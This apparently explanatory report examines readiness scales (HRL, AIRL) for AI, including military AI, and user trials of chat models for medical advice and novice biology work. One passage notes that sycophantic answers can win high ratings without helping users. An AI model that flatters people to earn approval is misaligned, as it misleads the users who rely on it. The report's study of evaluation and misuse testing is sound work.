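| 3 | Select candidate models and plan how to compare them | Decide how staff will learn that a job is urgent |
| 4 | Train and tune the model | Have staff rank jobs with an early prototype |
| 5 | Compare its output with experts' judgements in a simulation | Have staff rank jobs with a realistic prototype |
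| 6 | Connect it to the work-order system and check the effect | Test routine work and emergencies with representative staff |
| 7 | Measure its errors on live records | Test the final system with staff in a live setting |
| 8 | Set up monitoring and a way to retrain the model | Test the full range of tasks in real operations |
| 9 | Monitor performance and audit for bias | Review privacy, fairness and transparency |

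A product must meet every criterion to reach a level, so an accurate model cannot make up for confused staff. However, a single scale hides the reason for a low score. Under the original standard, a TRL of 7 and an HRL of 4 show that the product's problem is human readiness. On the combined scale, the same product is simply at level 4, and a manager has to check the underlying results to find the reason. Projects using this version would benefit from reporting the two results separately.

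Some criteria are also hard to apply as written. Level 8 requires a team to complete "ongoing monitoring", which has no end, so the sensible reading is that the monitoring must be in place and working. Yalim and Handley admit that many of the social criteria, such as appropriate interpretability, have no standard measure. Two organisations could examine the same tool in good faith and assign it different levels.

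The maintenance example shows what a team would do, but it includes no results from staff who used the tool. Yalim and Handley acknowledge that support for their framework currently comes from case studies and theory, and they call for robust evidence that it reduces errors or saves money. They also warn that its requirements, which include experts in two fields and years of monitoring, may be impractical for small organisations, though a frontier developer could presumably meet them.

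Yalim and Handley's most important reservation concerns generative models, which produce text or images instead of a score. Their output is unpredictable and may include falsehoods stated with confidence, and ordinary reliability measures are poorly suited to these problems. Companies also keep much about their models secret, which conflicts with the criterion of transparency. Yalim and Handley conclude that the framework may need "fundamental rethinking" for such systems. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) uses TRLs and HRLs to assess AI for aviation, but excludes generative and adaptive systems.

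### What HRL would a new chat model have?

No frontier developer appears to use HRL to decide on releases, so applying it to a frontier model is an extrapolation. Suppose a company's general chat model has passed its technical tests and stands at about TRL 8. The company has run it on benchmarks, and employees and paid contractors have rated thousands of its answers. However good this work is, it would not get the model past HRL 4. The employees are a convenience sample. The contractors may resemble the public more closely, but they are only judging answers, while real users rely on them to do something.

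The chart would classify a lag of four levels as very high risk. To close the lag, the company would have to give ordinary people realistic tasks and measure how well they did with the model's help. Testing the model alone isn't enough, because in at least one trial on medical advice the models did well on their own but the people using them did not. Ratings of the model's answers are also a poor substitute, because sycophantic answers can get high ratings without helping people do the task.

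A company can run user trials of this kind, but it is harder to determine which users and tasks to include, how long the results remain valid, and how much it can establish before release.

#### Users and uses without a boundary

HFES expects a team to specify its target population at level 3 and to test the full range of uses from level 6. An air force can list the missions its pilots fly. A chat model's developer can find the common uses by studying conversations with an earlier model, but those won't include the uses people start trying because the new model is more capable.

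Under the HFES standard, a product's use includes errors and misuse that a designer could reasonably foresee, so a company could not ignore a user who describes chest pain just because it had advertised the model for drafting letters. The standard also requires testing abnormal events, such as in-flight emergencies for a cockpit display. This requirement applies quite well to chat models, where such events might include a user in distress or one who has come to believe something false and dangerous.

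The requirement that the helmet fit 95% of personnel would be a poor standard for a public chat product. An air force can find other work for the few people the helmet doesn't fit, but a public chat product takes almost anyone. If it had 500 million users, a design that suited 95% of them would leave out 25 million, who might well include the people at greatest risk, such as children or people with a serious mental illness. Good average results in a user trial would therefore not be enough. The developer would need to test vulnerable groups separately, with more care over consent and supervision than an ordinary trial requires.

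Like a TRL, an HRL is probably more useful when assigned to a particular use than to a whole model, but it also has to specify the users. A model might be at HRL 7 for nurses who ask about drug doses and at HRL 4 for patients who ask the same questions.

Even a complete set of such ratings would leave out people who want to cause harm, because the standard concerns intended users. A product that is easier for intended users to use may also be easier for an attacker to use.

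#### Ratings that go out of date

In the draft standard, a system stays at HRL 9 as long as people use it. Upgrades typically go through a new development effort, in which human systems experts check the effects on users and reuse what they can from earlier reports. This is reasonable for a helmet, but a company can update a chat model far more often, and recruiting representative users for a proper trial might take longer than the time between updates.

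Yalim and Handley recommend repeating HRL assessments after each significant update and documenting every version, though they concede that deciding what counts as significant is subjective. A quick standard test, like the one that small edits would need under MLTRL, could be a user trial in which a fresh group does the same tasks with the old and new versions. Some of the answers could contain planted mistakes, much as HFES suggests causing errors on purpose to test a tracking system. If people caught fewer mistakes with the new version, the company would repeat the full assessment. The volunteers would have to know that the model might mislead them, which would make them more careful than ordinary users. The trial would therefore be better at comparing versions than at estimating how often people are misled in ordinary use.

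A rating can also go out of date when the model stays the same. Yalim and Handley mention that operators may become complacent with a mature system, and that fixed checkpoints may not detect this. Improvements can also encourage overreliance. Stroeve and colleagues cite Endsley, the former Air Force chief scientist, who observed that the more naturally an AI system communicates, the harder it is for people to tell how far to trust it. An update that made a model more accurate and more fluent could therefore raise its benchmark scores while making its remaining errors harder for users to catch, and a developer that retested only the model would miss the second effect.

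#### Levels that require real operation

HRL 9 requires a product in service, so a company that required HRL 9 before letting anyone outside use a model could never release one. Whether a model can reach HRL 8 before release is less clear. HRL 8 comes before full production, but the team has to test the finished product in real missions with representative users. For a chat model, a real mission means somebody using it for their own purpose, and the company has then arguably released it to that person.

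Staged release offers a way around this, because each stage can supply the evidence for the next. HFES describes a similar approach for military software. A team completes levels 3 to 6 by the time it has a minimal product to try out, reaches level 7 with the first release that gives users a minimal working capability, and level 9 with the full release. For a frontier model, this could mean reaching HRL 6 before limited access, HRL 8 before general access, and HRL 9 some months later if monitoring shows that people are using the model successfully.

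The quality of the evidence would depend on who the early users were. Companies often give a new model first to vetted partners, who tend to be experts and have colleagues to check their work. They can find technical faults, but they don't represent the public, so their experience would not count towards HRL 8 for a consumer product. Giving the model to a small random share of ordinary users would solve this, but it would expose them to risks they had not volunteered to take. With 500 million users, even 1% is five million people. Some harms also take months of conversation to develop, so a two-week trial would miss them.

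HRL 9 requires systematic monitoring of how people and the system perform together. The company's server records contain the conversation but not whether the user took the wrong dose or signed the bad lease afterwards. To find out, the company would have to later ask a sample of consenting users what they did and compare that with what a competent adviser would have recommended.

Staged release also depends on being able to withdraw the model, which a company cannot do after publishing the weights. Before an open release, the company would have to test the same model with real users through a closed release. Even then, the rating would apply only to the model as the company had offered it, not to altered copies.

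## A five-dimension readiness framework for national security AI

*A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments* (Browne, Pike and Bailey, 2024) adapts the TRL scale for national security as the AI Readiness Level (AIRL). Assessors rate a system on five dimensions and set a minimum standard for deployment. AIRL also covers a model's training data and whether anyone will monitor the model after launch, which TRL and HRL ratings reveal little about.

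Browne is a US Air Force test pilot, and Bailey chairs a department at the National Intelligence University. Their 2025 companion paper, *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, explains the dimensions in detail and applies them to combat systems.

### The five dimensions

| Dimension | What assessors rate | Evidence they could use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment | Whether the system keeps to its commanders' goals, ethical limits and rules of engagement | Experts' attempts to provoke forbidden actions, and reviews of behaviour logs |
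| Justified confidence | Whether test results support trusting the system at an acceptable risk | Error rates across many scenarios, including unusual and hostile ones |
| Governance | Whether an organisation can oversee the system throughout its life | Independent audits, version records, named people in charge, a way to shut the system off |
| Data readiness | Whether the training and test data suit the mission | Statistics on quality and coverage, a list of known gaps, a supply of new data |
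| Human readiness | Whether operators and commanders are prepared to work with the system | Qualification rates, exercises, surveys of what operators understand |

To illustrate **alignment**, Browne and Bailey use a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area before it strikes. It must respect no-strike zones and ceasefires, and must not look for targets outside its authorisation. Experts would test it in scenarios designed to make it break these limits, and a single violation would mean failure. But even 3,000 independent scenarios without a violation would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a violation rate above about one in 1,000, and only for situations like those tested.

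**Justified confidence** depends on what the tests covered. In the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, run by the US military research agency DARPA, an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in simulated one-on-one combat. But *Ready, Fire, Aim* (Browne, Harp and colleagues, 2025) points out that the agent had perfect information about its opponent's position, speed and direction, which the pilot lacked. In real combat, a display may show friendly aircraft as enemies, or aircraft where there are none. The trials were good evidence that the agent could manoeuvre, but they didn't test whether it could work out what was around it.

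The acceptable error rate also depends on the system's task. In Browne and Bailey's example, a commander might tolerate a system that is wrong 5% of the time if it only makes recommendations, but not if it controls a lethal weapon.

The framework includes **governance** because a system that was ready at deployment may become unready, for example after retraining. Browne and Bailey want operators to have a channel for reporting problems, and they want purchase contracts to let the military inspect and update the model. They admit that an organisation can have all the right procedures but treat them as a formality. A better sign of good governance is that the programme has carried out a safety board's recommendations.

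In the framework's example of **data readiness**, a drone whose vision model was trained only on summer images would get a low rating for winter operations, even if nobody had yet seen it fail in snow. A system trained mostly on simulations might get a middling rating, provided the team checked it against real data as soon as possible.

### How the minimums limit a system's level

According to Vasquez and colleagues, a system moves up the TRL scale under AIRL only if it meets minimum thresholds in all five dimensions. Suppose the drone has flown well in an operational setting, which would normally be enough for TRL 7, and the military wants to use it year-round. Its AIRL would stay lower until the team had collected winter images, retrained the model and tested it again. Excellent governance or well-trained operators would not make up for the missing images. In Browne and Bailey's version,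 a system reaches full readiness, the equivalent of TRL 9, only when it is satisfactory on all five dimensions.

Vasquez and colleagues use the same abbreviation, AIRL, for their own scale, but they treat missing evidence as neutral. A weak dimension lowers a project's level only if the project's description gives explicit evidence of a gap. This is reasonable for sorting projects by their written descriptions, but it would make a poor release gate, since a developer could pass by not looking for problems. Browne and Bailey put the burden of proof on the programme, so if nobody has tested the drone in winter, it hasn't met the minimum for winter.

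### The interviews and the case studies

The preprint draws on interviews with defence experts. In Vasquez and colleagues' summary, the experts considered the TRL scale an ineffective metric for AI. The summary doesn't give the number of experts or their positions, so it is hard to tell how widely people in defence share this view. Even if TRLs work badly for AI, these five dimensions may not work better.

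Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the Pentagon's first AI chief, also said that the department "is not well postured yet" to test AI or other software that needs continuous updates, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reports in *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. Browne and Bailey cite the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which found that government agencies had no common metrics for judging whether an AI system would perform as intended.

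Browne and colleagues then applied AIRL to several hypothetical systems with high TRLs and found that the systems often fell short in areas specific to AI. To help raise the ratings, they advise on alignment, transparency, governance, user interfaces and data management. Vasquez and colleagues report that commercially mature systems at TRL 9 scored as low as AIRL 1 in these case studies, but they don't name the systems or attribute the low scores to particular dimensions.

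Suppose an intelligence staff adopts a commercial chat model to summarise field reports. Millions of customers already use the model, and its maker rates it TRL 9. But the staff hasn't written any limits to test it against or tried it on its own reports. Nobody is in charge of monitoring it, the maker won't describe the training data, and the analysts haven't been trained to use it. The model would miss even low minimums on all five dimensions, so it would start at the bottom of the scale even though it had never malfunctioned.

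Part of this drop would happen under the ordinary TRL rules, since NASA would initially put the chat model at level 5 in its new environment. The new dimensions account only for the rest, so comparing a commercial TRL of 9 with a military AIRL of 1 overstates how much they reveal. The dimensions do give the staff a list of things to fix, which a TRL of 5 would not.

The case studies used hypothetical systems, so they show how the scoring works but not whether it predicts anything. Testing that would require rating real systems before deployment and checking whether those with low ratings later caused more problems.

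### Two meanings of human readiness

Browne and Bailey call their fifth dimension the Human Readiness Level (HRL). They mainly rate how prepared the users are, including their training, procedures and well-calibrated trust, whereas the HRL standard rates how fit the technology is for its users.

Suppose an air force buys a program that marks possible enemy vehicles in drone footage and uses colours to show how certain it is. All the analysts in the unit that receives it qualify on the program, the manual explains when to doubt it, and the commanders have rehearsed with it. But under time pressure, the analysts keep reading amber, which means "uncertain", as "confirmed". The unit could pass an assessment of its preparation, but the program should fail the HRL standard because representative users make dangerous mistakes with it in realistic conditions.

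The maker then replaces the colours with words, and new tests with representative analysts go well. The air force sends the improved program to another unit, whose analysts have had no training and don't know whether they may overrule it. The program now passes the HRL standard, but this unit is unprepared. Redesigning the display again would not help these analysts, just as more training might not have stopped analysts from misreading amber.

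The two meanings overlap. Browne and Bailey include interface design in their dimension, and the exercises they recommend might have exposed the problem with the colours. But they also suggest milestones such as qualifying a certain percentage of operators, which a unit can reach even with a badly designed program.

A different name would prevent some confusion, because MITRE's *TMaF Quick Start Packet* (2026), a guide to moving new technology into military use, has a separate "Warfighter Readiness Level" alongside TRL. That level rates whether people in the field are willing and able to adopt a technology. Ability is worth measuring in any setting, but willingness would be a misleading measure for a public chat model, because people who trust the model too much are very willing to use it.

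### Overlapping dimensions and unsettled thresholds

Browne and Bailey acknowledge that justified confidence overlaps with human readiness, since nobody should have confidence in a system that works well alone but confuses its operators. They also discuss a language model's tendency to make things up under alignment, justified confidence and data readiness, and decisions that nobody can explain under both governance and human readiness.

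Counting the same flaw several times does little harm when every dimension has its own minimum, because the team has to fix the flaw anyway. A bigger worry is that work on one dimension can be used to excuse a weakness in another. Browne and Bailey suggest that if a model occasionally invents facts, an analyst who is required to check its reports can catch the errors before they do damage. This may be sensible, but it uses good governance to make up for poor reliability, the kind of compensation that gates are supposed to prevent.

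The value of the human check depends on how many errors the analysts catch. Browne and Bailey would consider a model unready if it made things up 10% of the time. If analysts caught four out of five of the false reports, 2% of all reports would still be false when they reached a commander. An assessor could plant errors in a trial to measure the catch rate, then give the human check only as much weight as that rate justifies.

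The minimums are mostly undefined. Browne and Bailey describe alignment as partly a normative judgement and ask what would count as "aligned" enough. They provisionally answer that extensive testing should reveal no violations of certain constraints, but someone has to choose the constraints and decide how much testing is extensive. The National Academies, in their work on testing military AI, expect the right amount of testing to depend on context, including urgency, TRLs and HRLs, and the risks of using a system and of going without it.

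Engineers in older fields also rely on judgement, but they can draw on more agreement about acceptable risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces today's standards for safety-critical and defence systems to Cold War risk analyses of nuclear systems, which established how much risk society would accept. Governments have not agreed on comparable limits for AI, and the paper argues that the public should have a say in how much harm to human life is acceptable. Under AIRL, commanders and programme officials would decide this instead.

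The minimums can still be useful even though they depend on judgement. If a programme writes them down before testing begins, managers can't adjust them to fit the results. Browne and Bailey also recommend that an independent team do the assessment, because developers tend to be optimistic about their own systems. Two independent teams might still set different minimums for the same weapon, and the framework gives no way to decide which is right.

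### Deploying a system that has missed a gate

Browne and Bailey compare their minimums to gates, but they allow exceptions. If the need is urgent, a system might be deployed with one criterion only partly met, as long as decision-makers know about the shortfall and take steps to reduce the risk. Leaders may also knowingly waive the explainability requirement when a system performs very well but nobody can explain its decisions. Browne and Bailey would accept minimal human readiness at first deployment, with key staff trained and initial procedures in place, and expect it to rise during early use.

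Browne and Bailey are stricter elsewhere, and say that a low score on a criterion such as alignment or justified confidence should stop deployment until the team corrects it. This suggests two kinds of minimum, one that leaders can waive and one that they can't. But Browne and Bailey don't list which criteria belong to each kind, or say what counts as urgent, how far short a system may fall or when a waiver should expire.

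There is a reasonable case for allowing some waivers, because a rule with no exceptions would ignore the harm done by going without a system. For example, a base that comes under drone attack every night might be offered an AI-guided interceptor whose operators are only half trained. Waiting another month for them to finish training could lead to more deaths than their mistakes would.

The exception is harder to defend if the need is always urgent. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from an advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, quotes the US Secretary of War's call for AI adoption at "wartime speed". *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) also describes a Pentagon that wants rapid transformation. Under this kind of pressure, every programme manager can claim urgency, and the waiver could become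 the normal way to deploy. American weapons programmes have a record of starting with immature technologies against GAO's advice.

A waiver also assumes that someone can reduce the risk, which depends on why the system fell short. Training can continue after deployment, but *Ready, Fire, Aim*, by Browne and his co-authors, argues that AI's difficulties with perception, unfamiliar data and hostile interference are core limitations of the technology, which time and money won't necessarily overcome. The paper rejects even a cautious plan to keep autonomous aircraft close to piloted ones, arguing that it misunderstands the problem. On that view, nobody should waive a reliability requirement for an autonomous aircraft on the promise of a later fix.

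A stronger rule would name the minimums that nobody can waive and require a senior official outside the programme to sign any waiver of the others. Each waiver would apply to a stated use, expire on a fixed date and end early if certain failures occurred. An organisation can make exceptions possible but inconvenient, as with BP's requirement of fifteen signatures to use an immature technology.

AI companies also have urgent reasons to release early, such as a competitor's launch, but the company gets much of the benefit while its users and the public bear much of the risk. In the base commander's case, the people exposed to the risk include the soldiers whom the interceptor protects. A company that adopted AIRL would therefore have less justification for waivers than the military, and good reason to have someone outside the company approve them.

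### What carries over to a public chat model

Browne and Bailey limit their framework to narrow AI that performs specific tasks under human supervision. That boundary is blurry, since some of their own examples are chatbots and language models. In a policy report on machine learning, New Lines Institute (2026) calls the distinction between narrow and general models "quaint" and recommends investigating whether autonomous systems need their own readiness levels.

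The distinction still matters for assessment, however the technology has changed. Browne and Bailey would apply a light version of the framework to a logistics tool and the full version to an autonomous weapon. Choosing between the two versions is harder for the developer of a general-purpose model, which might plan a delivery route for one customer and advise another on a drug overdose a minute later.

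Governance would carry over best, because most of it is within the developer's control. A company can keep records of each version, put named people in charge of monitoring, commission outside audits and reassess the model when a new kind of failure appears.

Alignment testing for a public model would use the same method but need a different standard. Military testers can take their limits from orders, law and the rules of engagement. A public model has no commander, and its developer, its users and the people affected by its answers may all want different things, so the developer would have to write the limits itself before testers could try to make the model break them. A public model would also need much more testing. Even 3,000 tests without a violation could barely rule out a violation rate of one in 1,000, and at that rate a model handling 100 million conversations a day would produce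 100,000 violations daily.

Justified confidence would have to be specific to each use, for the same reason that a single TRL is ill-defined for a general model. Data readiness is even harder to assess, because a chat model has no defined mission for its data to represent. With a drone, an assessor can check that the training images include snow if the mission includes winter. For a chat model, assessors may find it more practical to check whether the *test* data cover its common and dangerous uses, and to treat the remaining uses as untested.

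A company mostly couldn't achieve human readiness in Browne and Bailey's sense, because it can't make the public take a course. They compare the operators of an AI system to pilots, who must qualify before they fly a new aircraft. For a risky function, a company could come close to that requirement by limiting access to users who have shown they understand the function, such as licensed professionals. For everyone else, it would have to rely on the design, which the HRL standard covers.

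None of the five dimensions directly measures how much harm a malicious user could do with a system. Browne and Bailey consider enemies who try to fool an AI system or corrupt its data, but they assume that its operators won't misuse it, whereas some members of the public would. Frontier developers set separate capability thresholds for misuse, and a company that used AIRL for a public release would need to add a sixth dimension to cover it.

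## A medical advice trial in which models did well alone and their users did not

Under the HRL standard, a developer would have to test a chat model with representative people doing realistic tasks. This takes longer than running a benchmark, so it is only worth doing if it reveals problems that tests of the model alone would miss. An Oxford-led randomised trial of medical advice found a large problem of this kind.

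### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) summarises the trial, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* after a preprint, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. The researchers recruited 1,298 people online, chosen to match the demographics of UK adults, and gave them medical scenarios written by doctors. In one, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends. In another, a new mother feels constantly out of breath and exhausted. Participants had to work out what might be wrong and what to do next, such as seeing a family doctor or going to an emergency department.

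Some participants used a language model, while a control group used whatever they would normally turn to at home, mainly Google, according to CNA Lifestyle's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*. The trial covered ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and three models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R. The researchers also tested the models on the scenarios on their own. The main results come from a Reuters report, carried as Newsmax's *Study* (2026).

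| Outcome | Models alone | People using the models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

The models on their own could nearly always recognise the condition, but people who used them did not do measurably better than the control group, who used web search.

Models working alone outperformed users by about 60 percentage points at identifying the condition but by only about 12 at choosing the course of action, partly because the models themselves chose the right action only a little more than half the time. For a patient, the action usually matters more. Someone who mistakes a brain haemorrhage for a migraine but still goes to hospital will probably get the right treatment, while someone who identifies it correctly but stays at home may die. A developer could have found this weakness without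 recruiting participants, by asking the models what the patient should do as well as what the patient had. The trial was needed to discover that people using the models would identify the condition far less often than the models did alone.

### Where the conversations went wrong

The researchers studied about 30 of the conversations in detail. Users often gave incomplete or wrong information, and the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect replies. CNA Lifestyle reports that about half the mistakes seemed to result from user error.

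Small differences in wording could change the advice completely. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed on the brain, including a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One mentioned the "worst headache ever" and got the correct advice, which was to go to hospital. The other mentioned a "terrible" headache and was advised to lie down in a dark room.

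When a model made a good suggestion, it often made bad ones too, and Bean and colleagues found that users struggled to tell them apart. If a reply recommends both rest and urgent care, the user still has to make the decision they wanted help with.

It is slightly unfair to call some of this "user error", because people often left out a symptom they didn't know mattered, and a doctor would have asked about it. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's own account and the tidy case description in a benchmark. In an ordinary consultation, the doctor finds out what worries the patient most, questions the patient's explanation and turns the story into something the next clinician can use. A benchmark that starts from a finished case description skips all of this. The paper therefore proposes testing whether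 a model asks the key questions before it gives advice, and whether it corrects a patient's unsafe plan.

Developers can train or instruct a model to ask more questions. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, ran four studies with 163 people in total and built a "Wayfinding AI" that asks for details before answering. In a randomised comparison, participants rated it more helpful and relevant than an ordinary model. People in the studies valued the questions even when answering them delayed the model's advice by several turns. This is encouraging, but the ratings don't show whether anyone made a better decision.

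Kopka and Feufel (2026) tried another approach, using prompts based on how people make decisions under uncertainty in real life. They found that such prompts can improve a model's advice on when to seek care, but said future studies must test the effect on users' decisions.

### What tests without users can predict

Bean and colleagues found that models with good scores on standard tests, which involve no real users, did badly with people. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) argues that such gaps come from unstated assumptions, not from poorly made benchmarks. One such assumption might be that patients mention every important symptom. If they don't, a better benchmark score won't help much. In the Oxford trial, perfect knowledge of the conditions would have added only about five points to the models' own score, while their users scored sixty points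 below them.

The paper still describes benchmarks as necessary, which seems right. A model that can't recognise a haemorrhage from a full description is unlikely to recognise one from a vague description. A bad score is therefore a good reason not to release a model for medical use, though a good score is a much weaker reason to release it.

The format of a test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gave five newer models the same medical cases in two forms. The models were right 63.6% of the time when the cases looked like exam questions and 70.1% when they read like messages from patients. Neither form involved a real person, so the higher figure doesn't show how well patients would do using the models.

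A simulated user, usually a second language model playing the patient, is cheaper than volunteers and can hold thousands of conversations overnight. But it is a good substitute only if it forgets and misunderstands the same things real patients do. A developer would have to check this against real people, and check again when people's habits changed. Simulated users are probably best for finding obvious failures before a human trial, so that developers don't recruit a thousand volunteers to test a model that already fails with an articulate simulated patient.

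The Oxford researchers did not assign HRLs, but their trial is close to what the standard calls for at levels 5 and 6. The participants resembled the public, some of the scenarios were emergencies, and the researchers measured decisions instead of satisfaction. A good result would have supported HRL 5 for questions about symptoms and partly supported HRL 6. It could not have supported HRL 7 or above, because the participants were at home with a made-up illness, without the fear or pain that might change how they wrote. The actual result suggests that all three models were at HRL 4 at best for this use, even though the public could already use them.

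### Whether newer models have closed the gap

OpenAI told CNA Lifestyle that it had phased out the model in the study and that its current models were significantly better at health questions. It cited internal data showing that many newer models were far less likely to make common mistakes, including in potentially urgent situations. Such improvement is plausible, especially for the choice of action, where the older models had a lot of room to improve. It is less clear that better knowledge would help users identify the condition, because the older models already had nearly all the knowledge needed for that. Helping users identify it depends on whether newer models ask better questions and give clearer answers.

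In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the trial's researchers responds to the objection that the models were old, saying that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. A study by Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues supports this. According to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, they tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for health questions, on 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. ChatGPT Health rated 52% of true emergencies as less urgent than doctors did, and 65% of non-urgent cases as more urgent. In some cases it told patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes to get checked within 24 to 48 hours when they needed to go straight to an emergency department.

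These figures are worrying, but they don't measure the gap between a model and its users, because the researchers wrote all the messages themselves. The comparison of exam questions with patients' messages, done in response to this study, also suggests that the exact percentages depend on the format. That comparison did not include ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in the researchers' region.

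Newer models may well have narrowed the gap, but there is no good measurement of it yet. That would require repeating the Oxford design with current models. The closest attempt is a Chinese trial, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, which enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. According to Veeva's entry for the trial, it randomly assigned people to use either the Chinese model DeepSeek or a search engine, and planned to compare them with the model alone and with doctors. Its results do not appear to be public, and neither do those of any similar trial with models from 2026.

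### Novices in a laboratory

People can also fail to turn a model's knowledge into something dangerous. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt biological procedures that stood in for skills with both legitimate and harmful uses. All the participants had the internet, and half also had frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a participant was in.

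Four of 77 people finished the main sequence of tasks with the models, and five of 76 finished it without them. The difference was not significant. The researchers had chosen the models partly because they had done well on biology benchmarks.

The result is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results across tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

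Their explanations for the small benefit resemble what happened in the Oxford trial. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to notice that an answer is wrong. Using the models more did not predict success on the one task where the researchers could test this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video demonstrates a physical skill better than text. Over the study, people who had the models became less convinced that the models helped, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

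The gap between models and their users is smaller on some tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology problems they could solve on a screen. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and often brought them close to the models' own scores or above them. This is probably because they could give the model a written problem and copy its answer. A patient, by contrast, has to decide what to mention, and a laboratory novice has to carry out the answer by hand. A benchmark score therefore predicts users' results best when the task requires little of them beyond relaying the question and answer.

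### Better usability can increase benefit and harm

A model that prompts patients for missing symptoms can help people who don't know what information to give it. Unless its safeguards prevent this, it could also help a novice with a dangerous project in the same way. Hong and colleagues suggest that guided prompting and augmented reality, which overlays instructions on what a person sees, could make models more useful to beginners in a laboratory. These features would help students, and might also remove some of the difficulties that limited the novices in the trial.

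A developer shouldn't leave a product confusing to keep it safe. Confusion harms every patient who uses it, while a determined attacker can practise, watch videos or find a better interface. Attackers also get more chances than patients. A patient with a haemorrhage may act on one bad answer, whereas participants in the laboratory trial could repeat each task as often as they liked. A developer can learn a fair amount about patients from an average result, but less about misuse, which may depend on a few unusually capable or persistent people.

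The developer can make the model easier to use for health questions while keeping strict limits on dangerous biology. This separates benefit from harm fairly well when the subjects are far apart, but less well when the same skill serves both. A misuse test can also go out of date even if the model hasn't changed. If a company found little danger with a plain chat window and then added a guided assistant, it would have to test again. A rise in a product's HRL is therefore a reason to repeat the misuse tests, even if its TRL stays the same.

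### Measuring what people can do with a model

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that developers should measure **uplift**, the change in what people can do when they have a model as well as ordinary tools. They recommend testing people alone, the model alone and people with the model on the same tasks. If *H* is the score of people alone, *A* that of the model alone and *HA* that of people with the model, there are two useful ratios:

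- uplift, *U* = *HA* / *H*
- synergy, *S* = *HA* / the larger of *H* and *A*

An uplift above 1 means that the model helps people. A synergy above 1 means that people and the model do better together than either does alone. Vaccaro and colleagues designed the uplift ratio for harmful tasks, but it applies equally well to medical advice. In the Oxford trial, the uplift was no greater than about 1, since model users did no better than the control group. The synergy was below 0.37 for identifying the condition and below 0.79 for choosing the course of action. A developer who had only the model's own score, *A*, would not know either ratio.

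The uplift ratio becomes unreliable when few people succeed. In the laboratory trial, two more successes in the model group would have raised the ratio for the main outcome from 0.79, at which people appeared to do worse with models, to about 1.2. If nobody succeeds unaided and somebody succeeds with the model, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model may have given people a new ability.

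They also argue that safety researchers should worry more about missing a real danger than about raising a false alarm. A study should be large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter, such as a fivefold increase. Researchers who find no significant difference should test whether the effect lies within limits they set in advance. The laboratory trial is fairly reassuring about a typical task by the fivefold standard, because the plausible range for the effect ended at 2.62. But a smaller uplift could matter if the possible harm were catastrophic, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

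Most developers publish less evidence than this. Vaccaro and colleagues review nine public evaluations, of which four give no sample size and the other five list at most 100 participants each.

### What a user trial costs before release

Bean and colleagues want developers to test models with real users before deployment, as drug companies test new medicines in clinical trials. The comparison is only partly apt, because a drug stays the same after its trial, while developers keep replacing their models. GPT-4o was being phased out by the time the Oxford results appeared in a journal.

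Much of that delay came after the trial, and a developer making its own release decision needn't wait for a journal. The Chinese trial enrolled all 6,360 participants and finished in just over nine weeks, and a smaller one could be quicker. By the standard formula, a company would need about 520 people in each of two groups to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 44% to 54% in the share who choose the right action. Paying each person £10 would cost a little over £10,000, plus the cost of doctors to write the scenarios and decide the right answers. This is a trivial sum for a frontier developer. Eight weeks of supervised laboratory work costs far more and would be hard to repeat for every version.

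Vaccaro and colleagues propose saving time by predicting uplift from benchmark scores, using a statistical model fitted to earlier human trials. Developers would then run new human trials only as a spot check or when the prediction passed a set limit. This could work eventually, but it needs more human trials first. Nine evaluations of different tasks, several reported without sample sizes, are too few to fit such a model, and the Oxford trial suggests that benchmark scores may predict users' results poorly.

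Delaying a better model also harms users. According to CNA Lifestyle, surveys found that about one in six adults used chatbots for health information at least once a month. If a company holds back a better model for two months, those people will keep asking the old one. A trial should therefore compare the new model with both the old one and a search engine. If the new model is clearly safer than the old one but no better than a search, the company has good reason to replace the old model but not to advertise the new one for medical advice.

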